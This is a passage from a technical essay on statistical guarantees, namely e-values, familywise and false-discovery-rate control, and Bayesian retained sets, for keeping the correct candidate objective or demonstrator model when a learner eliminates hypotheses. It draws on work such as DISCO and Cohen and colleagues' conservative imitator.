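The evidence is diluted because the assistant doesn't know which rival is correct. If it knew, it could put all the weight on that candidate and use a threshold of 20, but it would have no need to ask questions. Vovk and Wang also prove that when the combined evidence exceeds 1, no other symmetric method of combining e-values can beat the average without assumptions about how the e-values depend on one another. To do better, the assistant has to use some knowledge about the rivals.

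The assistant can give the rivals unequal weights before the first answer. Suppose it gives half the total weight to one favoured rival and divides the rest equally among the other 98. The favourite then needs a ratio of only 40, or a lead of three answers. Each of the others needs 3,920, which is still a lead of six. In this example, a good guess reduces the required lead by three answers, and a bad guess doesn't increase it because the steps between powers of 4 are so large.

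Another option is to test a candidate against all its rivals jointly, using the relationships among their predictions. De Heide cites a 2020 method by Katz-Samuels and colleagues that does this for some structured bandit problems and avoids an explicit union bound over the arms. De Heide also notes that for a fixed number of arms, the K − 1 matters less as the permitted error shrinks. In the formula above, lowering α from 5% to one in a million raises the first term from 3.0 to 13.8 and leaves the second at 4.6.

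Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential model confidence sets*, tested averaging on forecasting models. They compared models by prediction error, averaged the evidence against each model over all its rivals, and then applied closed testing in case several models tied for best. In one simulation, 49 forecasters predicted a series of 1,000 values, and only one forecaster was unbiased and had the right spread. At the 10% level, the surviving set shrank to 8.4 forecasters on average and kept the best one in all 1,000 runs. An older method, designed for a single check at the end, generally gave smaller sets when they applied it repeatedly, but it kept the best forecaster only about 80% of the time instead of the intended 90%.

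Because this simulation had a single best forecaster, closed testing was unnecessary. Leaving it out made the surviving sets slightly smaller. Arnold and colleagues also prove that averaging over the rivals first is at least as powerful as correcting all the pairwise comparisons separately.

### When several hypotheses can be true

Two candidates can both be correct if they predict the same probabilities for every question the assistant asks. This creates no extra risk if the assistant uses the same bet against both, because their e-processes are then identical and the assistant rules out either both or neither.

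A correction is necessary when several hypotheses can be true and the evidence against each can mislead separately. Suppose an assistant serves 20 people and keeps a pool of candidates for each, with one correct candidate per pool. If it wrongly rules out each correct candidate with probability 5%, independently, it rules out at least one of them with probability 64%. To keep all 20 with probability 95%, it can test each candidate at 0.25%, which raises the threshold from 20 to 400. Against a fixed rival, the required lead increases from three answers to five.

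The assistant doesn't need this correction if several candidates are correct for the same person and keeping any one of them is enough, because each survives with probability at least 95%. The correction is worth its drawbacks when losing even one correct candidate would do harm, for example when the candidates belong to 20 different people.

Hartog and Lei (2025), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, develop closed testing for this situation. Their version of Holm's procedure adds up how far each e-value below 1/α falls short of 1/α, adds that total to 1/α to get a threshold, and rejects the hypotheses whose e-values reach it.

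Suppose the e-values against four separate claims about a person's values are 45, 30, 17 and 12, and α is 5%. The last two fall short of 20 by 3 and 8, so the threshold is 20 + 3 + 8 = 31. The assistant rejects only the first claim. Without a correction it would also have rejected the second, and with a Bonferroni threshold of 80 it would have rejected none.

The rule is most useful when few of the claims are true. If the assistant tests 100 claims, of which three are true, and has e-values above 20 against all the false ones, the threshold is at most 4/0.05 = 80. The usual Holm procedure, applied to the same e-values, rejects nothing unless one of them reaches 2,000.

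Hartog and Lei also prove that if the assistant applies their procedure after every answer, using the current e-values each time, the probability that it ever rejects a true claim is still at most α. Substituting each claim's highest e-value so far can break this guarantee, because a running maximum is not an e-value. If the claims' e-processes are independent, though, the error rate remains close to α when α is small. Hartog and Lei caution that ordinary p-values can be much more powerful in studies with a fixed sample size and a well-specified model, so their procedure is best suited to continuous monitoring.

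Claims about one person often overlap. For example, "this person prefers A to B" and "this person prefers A to C" can both be true. It may still be possible to use the partitioning principle by dividing such claims into separate cases, such as complete rankings of A, B and C, since a person has only one. Al Mohamad and colleagues use complete rankings as their cases when they rank institutions such as hospitals, and they test each ranking at the full level α. Three institutions have 13 possible rankings, counting ties. A person's possible rankings of ten outcomes would number about 102 million. Testing them all would require no correction for multiple tests, but the computation could be very slow without shortcuts. Al Mohamad and colleagues find shortcuts that make their method practical for at least 50 institutions.

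### Candidates that arrive late

A designer may think of a new candidate after the person has already answered 50 questions. The assistant can test it on all 50 answers, as long as it reuses the bets it made at the time. If the new candidate is correct, the bets against it were fair when they were made, even though no one had thought of it yet. The assistant would therefore eliminate it with probability at most 5%, even if it uses only the old answers.

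The new candidate can serve as a rival in the bets only from question 51 onwards, because the assistant must choose each rival before hearing the answer. For example, the assistant could move 1% of its current winnings in each game onto the new candidate's predictions. A candidate inspired by the old answers also tends to fit them, so surviving them is little evidence in its favour.

If new claims keep arriving and several may be true, the assistant can divide α among them in advance, for example by giving the kth claim a share of 1/[k(k + 1)]. These shares never total more than 1, however many claims arrive. The e-value threshold would be 40 for the first claim, 120 for the second and 2,200 for the tenth. If earlier answers suggested a claim, the assistant should choose the bet against it when the claim arises and count only later answers. Hartog and Lei's procedure assumes a fixed list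 of hypotheses, but for claims that arrive in sequence they point to a method that Fischer and Ramdas published in 2024.

### Deleting models and trusting the most cautious survivor

Tavory and Cohen (2026), in *Prequential E-Values for Selected-GP Near-Optimality Certificates*, combine these ideas in a working system. They work on optimization, not human values, but they also keep a pool of candidate models, delete those that the data contradict, and act on the rest.

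Some computer programs search for the best settings of a machine learning system when each trial takes a lot of computation. Such a program should stop once it can certify that the best setting it has tried is within a margin ε of the best possible one. That requires a lower bound on how good the chosen setting is and an upper bound on how good any untried setting could be. The upper bound comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function at untried points and gives each prediction an uncertainty band. If the bands are too narrow, the upper bound will be too low and the program may stop too early.

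The procedure works as follows:

1. Before the search starts, the user declares m fully specified Gaussian process models.
2. Before each trial, every model sets a limit for the next score. If the model is valid, the score exceeds this limit with probability at most q.
3. The program keeps a running bet against each model. It multiplies the winnings by 1 + η(1 − q) if the score exceeds the limit and by 1 − ηq otherwise, where η is the size of the bet. With q = 10% and η = 5, for example, the factors are 5.5 and 0.5, which average 1 when the limit fails exactly 10% of the time.
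4. The program deletes a model when the winnings against it reach 1/δ_U, where δ_U is the permitted chance of deleting a valid model.
5. The program takes the highest upper bound among the surviving models. It issues a certificate if the lower bound for the chosen setting is within ε of that figure. If no model survives, it abstains.

The guarantee requires at least one of the declared models to be valid. A false certificate is then possible only if the lower bound fails, the valid model's band fails to cover the true function, or the program deletes the valid model. If the first two have probabilities of at most α_L and α_U, the chance of ever issuing a false certificate is at most

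α_L + α_U + δ_U.

This bound does not depend on the number of models. Each model faces one bet, based on its own predictions, so the other 99 models don't give a valid model more chances to be ruled out. The program also doesn't need to know which survivor is valid, because the highest upper bound among the survivors is at least as high as the valid model's. Choosing the survivor with the lowest bound instead would favour models that happen to be overconfident. Adding models can still raise the highest bound and make the program abstain more often.

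Tavory and Cohen compared this procedure with the common practice of fitting a model to the data and then treating it as if it had been fixed in advance. They used artificial functions with known optima, so they could check every certificate. These are the results from 512 random seeds on a difficult set of three-dimensional functions:

| Method | Correct certificate | False certificate | No certificate |
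|---|---|---|---|
| Delete models by e-process, use the most cautious survivor | 0.280 | 0.091 | 0.629 |
| Fit a model, then certify | 0.267 | 0.183 | 0.550 |

The e-process method halved the risk of a false certificate and issued slightly more correct ones. About a quarter of its certificates were still false, compared with 41% for the other method. The theorem limits the chance that a search ends in a false certificate, and a program that abstains in most searches can keep that chance fairly low even if many of the certificates it issues are wrong.

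The e-process method issued more certificates, both correct and false, than a method that picked one of the declared models at random before the search and kept it throughout. It issued 3.0 extra correct certificates for every extra false one in three dimensions, and 13.5 in four. Most of the gain came from the smoother functions. On the hardest third of the functions, both methods usually abstained.

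Abstention becomes more common as the number of settings grows, because the trials leave larger gaps in which a better setting could lie. Tavory and Cohen report that with tens or hundreds of trials, the upper bounds become weak beyond a few settings. The program can then do better only if the user makes stronger assumptions about the function.

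## Limiting the share of wrong eliminations: false discovery rate control

Familywise error control counts one false rejection in a thousand as a failure. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed limiting the share of rejections that are false instead. The false discovery proportion is

FDP = (true hypotheses rejected) / (all hypotheses rejected),

or 0 if the test rejects nothing. The false discovery rate (FDR) is its expected value. At an FDR of 10%, a researcher who rejects 100 hypotheses can expect about ten of the rejections to be false. This is only an average. A procedure that gets everything right 19 times out of 20 and everything wrong the other time has an FDR of 5%.

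In the lecture notes *HDS 2. False discovery rate*, Pirinen (2021) simulates 1,000 tests, 100 of which concern real effects. Rejecting "no effect" whenever the p-value is below 5% gives 139 rejections, 49 of them false. The Bonferroni correction makes no false rejections but finds only 27 of the 100 effects. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure finds 64 and makes two false rejections.

If every hypothesis is true, every rejection is wrong, so the FDR equals the familywise error rate. The two rates differ more as more of the hypotheses are false, and in a pool of candidate objectives nearly all of them are false.

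### The two procedures

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) takes a p-value for each of m hypotheses and works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the kth smallest with the limit kα/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is within its limit.
4. Reject the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values, including any that missed their own limits.

Suppose the procedure rejects the k hypotheses with p-values of at most t. If m₀ of the m hypotheses are true, about m₀t of them will have p-values that low by chance, so the share of rejections that are wrong is about m₀t/k. This is at most mt/k, and requiring mt/k ≤ α gives the limit in step 2. For independent tests the FDR is at most αm₀/m, which is well below α when few hypotheses are true.

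The proof requires the p-values to be independent or to have a certain kind of positive dependence. The p-values of candidate objectives can easily violate this, because an answer that counts against one candidate often counts in favour of another. A 2001 version by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows any dependence, but it divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 5.2 for 100 hypotheses.

The e-value version, e-BH, which Wang and Ramdas published in 2022, allows any dependence among the e-values without that penalty. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least m/(kα), and rejects the k hypotheses with the largest e-values. Each rejected hypothesis has an e-value e of at least m/(kα), so 1/k is at most αe/m. The false share is the sum of 1/k over the true hypotheses that e-BH rejects, so it is at most α/m times the sum of the e-values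 of all the true hypotheses. Each of these m₀ e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most αm₀/m.

The four claims from the previous section have e-values of 45, 30, 17 and 12. At α = 5% the e-BH thresholds are 80, 40, 26.7 and 20. Each e-value is below its threshold, so e-BH rejects nothing. If the second e-value were 40 instead of 30, e-BH would reject the first two claims, even though the first e-value is still below its own threshold of 80.

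### Dropping all hundred candidates

Suppose an assistant has 100 candidate objectives, exactly one of them correct, and rejects them all before asking any questions. One of the 100 rejections is false, so the false share is always 1%. The assistant has controlled the FDR at 5% but has certainly rejected the correct candidate. It could also keep one wrong candidate and reject the other 99, for a false share of 1/99, and then act on the wrong candidate it kept.

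With a pool of 20 or more candidates, a procedure can meet a 5% FDR limit and still always eliminate the correct one. In a pool of 100, eliminating the correct candidate makes the false share of eliminations at least 1%, so the probability of eliminating it is at most 100 times the FDR. To guarantee that this probability is at most 5%, the designer would have to set the FDR limit at 0.05%.

The same conclusion follows from a general theorem. Goeman, de Heide and Solari (2025), in *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control*, prove that every procedure that controls the FDR is a case of the following recipe:

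1. List every set S of hypotheses that could be exactly the true ones.
2. For each S, choose an e-value that is valid if S is exactly the set of true hypotheses.
3. Allow the rejection of a set R only if, for every S on the list, α times the e-value for S is at least the share of R that belongs to S.

The share of wrong eliminations is then at most α times the e-value of the true set, whichever set that is, and the expected value of that product is at most α.

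With 100 unrelated hypotheses, there are about 10³⁰ possible sets of true ones. If exactly one candidate is correct, only 100 sets are possible, one for each candidate. If the assistant drops r candidates and the correct one is among them, 1/r of the eliminations are wrong, so each dropped candidate needs an e-value of at least 1/(rα). At α = 5%, the minimum e-value is 20 for dropping one candidate, 2 for dropping ten, 1 for dropping 20 and 0.2 for dropping all 100.

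An e-value of 1 is no evidence for or against a candidate. At 0.2, the bets against the candidate have lost 80% of their stake, so the answers favour it, but the assistant may still eliminate it. Goeman and colleagues present the removal of impossible sets as a gain in power, which it is when a false rejection is only one entry in a long list of rejections.

### Why BH and e-BH still protect the correct candidate

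Neither BH nor e-BH goes this far. BH's limit is kα/m, and k cannot exceed m, so BH never rejects a hypothesis with a p-value above α. For the same reason, e-BH never rejects one with an e-value below 1/α. With 100 candidates and α = 5%, e-BH requires an e-value of at least 2,000 to drop one candidate, 200 each to drop ten and 20 each to drop all of them. Because the threshold is never below 20, e-BH drops the correct candidate with probability at most 5%, even under repeated checks if the e-values are e-processes.

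This protection comes from the limit on each candidate's own evidence, so the assistant can also get it with a plain threshold. Dropping every candidate whose e-value reaches 20 gives the same 5% guarantee and removes everything e-BH would remove, and sometimes more. In a pool with one correct candidate, e-BH therefore has no advantage over the plain threshold.

Newer procedures can lose the protection. BH and e-BH hold the FDR to αm₀/m when the designer asked only for α, and statisticians have looked for ways to use the difference to reject more hypotheses. In *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025) extend the e-partitioning recipe to other error rates and use it to build a closed version of e-BH. Closed e-BH averages the e-values in each set S to get the e-value for S.

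For the four claims above, closed e-BH rejects all four, where e-BH rejected none. The hardest sets to satisfy are those with the smallest e-values:

| Claims assumed true | Average e-value | α × average | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one with 12 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Those with 17 and 12 | 14.5 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Those with 30, 17 and 12 | 19.7 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| All four | 26 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

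The third column exceeds the fourth in every row, so the rejection is allowed. Yet two of the claims have e-values below 20, and the probability that a true claim has an e-value of 12 or more can be as high as 1/12, or 8.3%.

BH has a similar successor, closed BH. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) gives an example with seven hypotheses whose p-values, at α = 5%, would be 1.4%, 1.4%, 2.9%, 2.9%, 5%, 9.4% and 10%. BH rejects two of them, while closed BH rejects six, including the one at 9.4%. Goeman recommends closed BH to anyone who wants as many rejections as possible at a given FDR, and finds that it gains most when few of the hypotheses are true. Few hypotheses are true in a pool of candidate objectives, but an extra rejection there could eliminate the correct objective.

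Some of these methods keep the limit on each hypothesis. The closed version of Benjamini and Yekutieli's procedure never rejects a hypothesis whose p-value is above α. To avoid confusing users, Goeman's software by default reports adjusted p-values that are no smaller than the original ones, and using those adjusted values restores the limit.

### A thousand features

FDR control seems more natural when an analyst tests many separate claims of the form "this feature matters to the person". Many such claims can be true at once, and wrongly eliminating one loses only part of the objective. As before, the null hypothesis should be that the feature matters by at least some set amount.

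Suppose 50 of 1,000 features matter to a person, and an analyst deletes 900 features, including 45 of those 50. Only 5% of the deletions (45/900) are wrong, which looks acceptable, but the person has lost 90% of the features that matter to them.

An analyst could get this result without any data. Since 5% of the features matter, deleting 900 at random would remove 45 that matter on average. Deleting all 1,000 also gives a false share of exactly 5%.

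The false share divides the number of mistakes by the number of deletions, which are mostly of features nobody cares about. The person would rather know what share of the features that matter has been deleted. Xu and colleagues list this share among the error rates their theory covers, under the name "average error rate". Testing each feature at the 5% level is enough to hold it at 5%. BH is at least this strict because it never rejects a p-value above 5%, so on average it deletes at most 2.5 of the 50 features that matter. So although the FDR criterion permits the loss of 45 features, BH would rarely cause it.

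Adaptive versions of BH, a common refinement, estimate the proportion of null hypotheses that are true and divide α by that estimate, so they can reject p-values above α. This changes little in genetics, where most genes have no effect on a given disease and most null hypotheses are therefore true. Here only 5% of the nulls are true, so an adaptive procedure with a perfect estimate would raise the highest p-value limit to 0.05/0.05 = 1 and delete every feature, whatever the answers were.

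Even an average loss of 2.5 features may be too many, and an analyst who cannot afford to lose any needs familywise control.

### Padding the pool

A designer can also lower the false share by adding candidates that are obviously wrong. If ten plausible candidates are dropped and one of them is correct, the false share is 10%, which exceeds a 5% limit. If the designer adds ten absurd candidates, such as "this person wants to lose as much money as possible", dropping all 20 lowers the share to 5% and meets the limit, even though the correct candidate is still dropped.

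Padding the pool with easily rejected hypotheses also loosens BH's thresholds. Pirinen gives four p-values of 1.4%, 5%, 9% and 16%. BH at the 5% level rejects none of them, because the limit for the smallest is 1.25%. Adding a fifth hypothesis with a p-value of 0.1% makes 1.4% the second smallest, which raises its limit to 2%, so BH now rejects it. With e-BH at the same level, a candidate with the only large e-value in a pool of ten needs an e-value of at least 200 to be eliminated. If the designer adds 90 absurd candidates with enormous e-values, the original candidate needs only about 22. Padding cannot raise BH's p-value threshold above α or lower e-BH's e-value threshold below 1/α, but adaptive and closed procedures can go beyond these limits.

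The guarantee covers the whole list of rejections, so it may not hold for someone who then reports only the interesting ones. Finner and Roters warned in 2001 that researchers can "cheat with FDR" in this way, deliberately or not. Goeman and colleagues' recipe identifies which shorter lists keep the guarantee. Because a one-hypothesis list has a false share of either 0 or 100%, they prove that rejecting every hypothesis that keeps the guarantee when listed alone also controls the familywise error rate. In a pool with one correct candidate, a candidate qualifies when its e-value is at least 20, the same as the plain threshold.

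### Screening, where the false share matters

FDR control suits a search that produces many findings when each false one does little harm and someone can check it later. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to such a search at Google DeepMind, in which one AI model looks for patterns in the behaviour of another. A typical null hypothesis is that the target model, asked to summarize a famous novel, exceeds 100 words at most 20% of the time. Rejecting it adds a pattern to the report.

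Without statistical tests, AI agents report many patterns that are not there. Madras and colleagues tried five existing ways of prompting an agent to find patterns and estimated their FDRs at about 40% to 95%. They then used half of each method's queries to find patterns and the other half to test them. They converted each p-value p into the e-value κp^(κ−1), with κ fixed in advance between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 1% becomes an e-value of 5. They then applied e-BH to the e-values. This procedure lowered the FDR to around the 10% target, but the methods found 36% fewer real patterns on average.

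Part of the loss comes from having to fix the number of hypotheses in advance. If the agent plans for 100 hypotheses and tests 50, e-BH treats the missing 50 as having e-values of zero, which doubles every threshold. Their own method, DISCO, uses the number of hypotheses actually tested:

1. An agent proposes a hypothesis or returns to an earlier one.
2. The program sends a batch of queries to the target model, computes a p-value, converts it and multiplies the hypothesis's running e-value by the result.
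3. It freezes the hypothesis once the running e-value reaches a ceiling (50 in the main experiments) or after a set number of batches (three).
4. When the queries run out, it applies e-BH with the actual number of hypotheses.

The difficulty is that the agent could let the results influence how many hypotheses it tests. In the basic version, the agent therefore sees only which broad range each running e-value falls in, and never the target's outputs. The FDR is then at most

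αA + KP,

where A is the largest expected final e-value of a true null that stays below the ceiling, K is the most hypotheses the agent could test, and P is the chance that a true null reaches the ceiling. The proof assumes that the distribution of p-values under a true null is known and that the target's response to a query does not depend on earlier queries. A fixed AI model meets the second condition, but a person who remembers the last question may not.

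In the experiments, Madras and colleagues calculated a version of the bound after each run and expected it to hold about 97% of the time on average. The two text tasks were to find dishes whose recipes come out longer in French than in English, and to find requests that the target answers without hedging. The three image tasks concerned the colour of cats, the handedness of people and the accuracy of mirror images. They checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries and counted it as replicated if the p-value was at most 5%. The table gives the average number of patterns per run. Every method had the same query budget.

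| Method | Text: reported | Text: replicated | Images: reported | Images: replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the target about itself | 7.5 | 1.0 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Agent that keeps a research log | 7.5 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| The same agent, with e-BH | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Running e-values, pool size fixed in advance | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

DISCO found over 60% more replicated patterns than the version with a fixed pool size, and its estimated FDR was about 1% or less. It did poorly on mirror images, finding about one pattern per run.

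They also tested the plain rule of reporting any pattern whose running e-value passes 1/α. Its estimated FDR was about 1% on these tasks, but exceeded the target in a simulation where real patterns were rare. When nearly every null is true, even a small per-null error rate can produce more false reports than there are real patterns. The plain rule is the right one for eliminating candidate objectives, where few nulls are true and one of those must not be rejected.

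A value learner could still use FDR to decide what to ask about. It could test the null "this feature does not matter" for each of 1,000 features, apply e-BH at 10%, and ask the person next about the features that pass. About a tenth of those features might not matter, which would waste some questions. The features that did not pass would remain candidates.

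## An imitator that keeps every plausible model of its demonstrator

A learner can also use its surviving hypotheses to decide when to act and when to ask. The most fully worked-out case is in imitation learning, where a system watches a person, the demonstrator, and tries to act as that person would. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) design an imitator that keeps every plausible model of the demonstrator and tends to hand the decision back to the demonstrator when those models disagree.

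The candidates here are models of a person's behaviour, not objectives. Each assigns a probability to every action the demonstrator might take next, given everything that has happened so far. A candidate objective paired with a response model does the same, so the hundred candidates from earlier could serve as demonstrator models, and the results about keeping the correct one carry over.

Unlike a system that learns values, an imitator uses the surviving models to copy the person, including their mistakes. If the person picks the better option 80% of the time, a perfect imitator does too, while a system that knew the objective could pick it every time. But the imitator never has to separate what the person wants from how the person errs. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, a comment on LessWrong, argues that any other solution to alignment has to solve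 imitation implicitly, by building a model of the person's preferences.

Earlier theory of imitation assumed an environment that restarts, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues instead study an imitator that has one continuous run, in which its actions affect the situations it meets later. The demonstrator may change over time in any way that some model in the pool describes.

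### Why the correct model keeps its weight

The guarantee relies on a property of Bayes' rule. For the correct candidate, the ratio of prior probability to current posterior starts at 1 and its expected value stays at 1, so the ratio is an e-process.

To see why, let w be the correct candidate's current posterior and p(a) the probability it gives to answer a. Let wᵢ and pᵢ(a) be the same quantities for candidate i, with the correct one included among them. After answer a, Bayes' rule changes the correct candidate's posterior to w × p(a) / Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ(a). The expected value of one over the new posterior is therefore

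Σₐ p(a) × [Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ(a)] / [w × p(a)] = (1/w) × Σᵢ wᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) = 1/w.

The last step works because each candidate's probabilities add up to 1, and so do the weights. (If the correct candidate rules out some answers entirely, the expected value can only be lower.)

With 100 equally weighted candidates, the correct one starts at 1%, so the inverse of its posterior is 100. Suppose it predicts one answer to the first question and the other 99 all predict the opposite. If the person answers as the correct candidate predicts, which has probability 0.8, its posterior rises to 3.9% and the inverse falls to 25.75. If the person slips, which has probability 0.2, the posterior drops to 0.25% and the inverse rises to 397. The average inverse is still 0.8 × 25.75 + 0.2 × 397 = 100.

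Ville's inequality then gives the Bayesian rule described earlier: the probability that the correct candidate's posterior ever falls to δ times its prior is at most δ. For the hundred candidates and δ = 5%, a candidate is ruled out when its posterior falls to 0.0005. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) uses this prior–posterior ratio to build confidence sequences.

The imitator sees the demonstrator act only when it asks. On the other steps the weights don't change, so the ratio doesn't change either, and the argument still holds.

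### A pessimistic forerunner

Two years earlier, Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had applied the same property to a reinforcement learner, which tries to maximize a numerical reward. Its candidates are models of the world. At each step, it collects models, starting with the most probable, until their total posterior probability exceeds β. It then follows the plan whose worst-case reward across those models is highest. It can also let a mentor choose the action.

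A model with a posterior above 1 − β is always in this set, because the other models together hold less than β of the posterior. The agent therefore drops the true model with probability at most (1 − β)/w, where w is that model's prior. With 100 equally weighted models and β = 99.95%, this probability is at most 5%.

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns events that have never happened before, including disasters that nobody thought to describe to the agent. For each such event, they consider a false twin of the true model. The twin makes the same predictions until the event happens, and after that it predicts zero reward for ever. Until the event happens, no observation can separate the two, so the twin's weight stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's. While the twin is in the set, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another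 plan, or defers to the mentor if every plan is worth zero. The chance that it ever causes the event for the first time by its own choice is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w).

So the agent is safe because it keeps a particular wrong model, which may have very little weight. If c is one in a thousand, the hundred-model agent needs β = 99.99995% to keep the risk at 5%. The pool must also contain a twin for every event that matters. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including all world-models up to a given level of computational complexity, which makes the agent impractical to run.

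The agent also defers when a mentor would probably do much better. It draws a world-model and a mentor-model at random from its beliefs, calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world, and defers if this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it defers goes to zero, but Cohen and Hutter have no bound on how long this takes.

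Pessimism does not make the agent an imitator, however close β is to 1. In one of their examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much as tails. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, so an observer who watches long enough can tell the two apart. An agent that improves on its mentor may be welcome, but it gives no general assurance that events will unfold as they would have under the mentor. The later imitator is meant to give that assurance.

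### The retained set

Cohen and colleagues rank the demonstrator models by posterior weight. The imitator retains a model if its weight is at least α times the total weight of all models at least as likely, itself included:

wₙ ≥ α × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where wₙ is the nth largest weight. With weights of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% and α = 5%, the third model stays, because 9% is more than 5% of 99%. The fourth goes, because 1% is less than 5% of 100%.

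Here α is a cut-off on weights, not the level of a test. The two are linked by the prior weight of the correct model, w, as the proof shows:

1. The total in the formula is never more than 1, so any model with a posterior above α passes.
2. The correct model can therefore leave the set only if its posterior has fallen to α or below. Its prior–posterior ratio is then at least w/α.
3. By Ville's inequality, the ratio ever reaches w/α with probability at most α/w.
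4. If α is at most δ × w, the correct model stays in the set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ.

For the hundred candidates and δ = 5%, this again gives α = 0.0005. The imitator recalculates the set after every answer, so a model that has dropped out can return.

The retained set never holds more than 1/α models, even if the pool is infinite. Every model ranked above the nth has at least as much weight as the nth model's weight, wₙ, so the top n models have a total weight of at least n × wₙ. The nth model can therefore be retained only if n is at most 1/α.

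### Acting on the lowest probability

The imitator takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any retained model assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, θ, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

If all the retained candidates in the running example assign the higher probability to the same option, the minimums are 0.8 and 0.2, and the imitator never asks. If even one assigns the higher probability to the other option, both minimums are 0.2, so the imitator takes each option 20% of the time and asks the demonstrator the remaining 60%. This holds however little weight that candidate has, as long as it is in the set.

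As long as the correct model is in the set, the minimum probability for any action can't exceed the demonstrator's true probability of taking it. The imitator's total probability of taking an action, including the times it asks, is therefore at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's. In the example, the worse option gets 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, or 1.6 times the person's 0.2.

An imitator that averaged the models by weight would have no such limit. If a model with 1% of the weight predicts an action that the correct model rules out, the averaging imitator takes that action 1% of the time, whereas the minimum probability across the models is zero. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when designers use a predictive model of a trusted policy to restrain a reward-maximizing system. It proposes replacing the principle in its title with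 "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

### How often it asks

The first theorem limits the cubes of the query probabilities, summed over an endless run. With |A| possible actions, the expected sum is at most

|A| × (1/α)³ × (24/w + 12).

A constant rate of asking would make the sum infinite, so the rate has to fall. The imitator may still ask infinitely often, for instance if it asks with probability 1/√t at step t. The sum uses the cube of θ because the retained models' squared prediction errors have a finite total over the answers the imitator receives. It receives an answer only with probability θ, which adds another factor of θ.

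The bound is numerically very loose. For the hundred candidates with two options and α = 0.0005, it is about 39 trillion, though ten well-chosen questions are enough on average to eliminate a wrong candidate. Halving the correct model's prior w also multiplies the bound by about 16, because α has to shrink along with w. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

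### Unlikely events

Another theorem limits how likely the imitator is to cause events that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had chosen every action. It assumes that the environment and the demonstrator respond only to the action taken, not to who chose it. At each step, the imitator makes any continuation at most 1 + θ times as likely as the demonstrator would, where θ is the probability of querying the demonstrator at that step. Over a whole history, the product of these factors is at most e raised to the sum of the query probabilities. If that sum never exceeds 3, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator has at most about a 20-in-a-million chance under the imitator while the correct model stays in the set.

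The difficulty is that the theorem limits querying only on average, and a rare event may be one in which the imitator asks far more than usual. Cohen and colleagues therefore prove something weaker. If the event has probability P under the demonstrator within t steps, and s is the bound on querying from the first theorem, then the imitator's probability is at most roughly

t²s / [ln(t²s / 27P)]³,

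leaving out a smaller term in the denominator. This goes to zero as P does, but very slowly. For the hundred candidates, it says nothing about even a single step until P is below about 10⁻¹⁴⁷⁰⁰, although the simple argument shows that one step can at most double the probability.

The theorem also excludes runs in which the correct model leaves the set, which can happen with probability up to δ. A δ of 5% is therefore no use against a one-in-a-million disaster. The hundred-candidate imitator would need α = 10⁻⁸ to reduce the risk of wrong elimination to one in a million. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the correct model's prior.

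### A travel agency with three fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the imitator with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, so there are 16 possible recommendations. The agent does nothing when no client needs a restaurant, which brings the number of possible actions to 17. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the demonstrator.

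A client quits if the recommendations so far favour some wrong set of probabilities over the right one by more than 100 to 1. A client who always wants a starred restaurant quits after one recommendation without a star.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries in 2¹⁵ (32,768) steps, across 20 runs with different random seeds, and no client quit. Clients ask for a restaurant on three of every eight steps, so the imitator passed about 4% of the requests on to the demonstrator.

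The imitator was still cautious after 1,000 steps of one run. One option for the second client was a photogenic restaurant with a Michelin star, few vegetarian dishes and no unfamiliar local specialties. The retained models assigned this option probabilities from 11% to 44%, so the imitator itself chose it only 11% of the time.

If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem limits the chance of ever losing the correct one to 531,441 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about five in a billion. The theorem on querying allows a total of about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the imitator did far better than its guarantee. Twenty runs without a loss are weaker evidence about the clients, because a failure rate of up to 14% per run is compatible with that result at 95% confidence. The simulation also guaranteed that the imitator's pool contained the demonstrator.

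### Choosing α without knowing the prior

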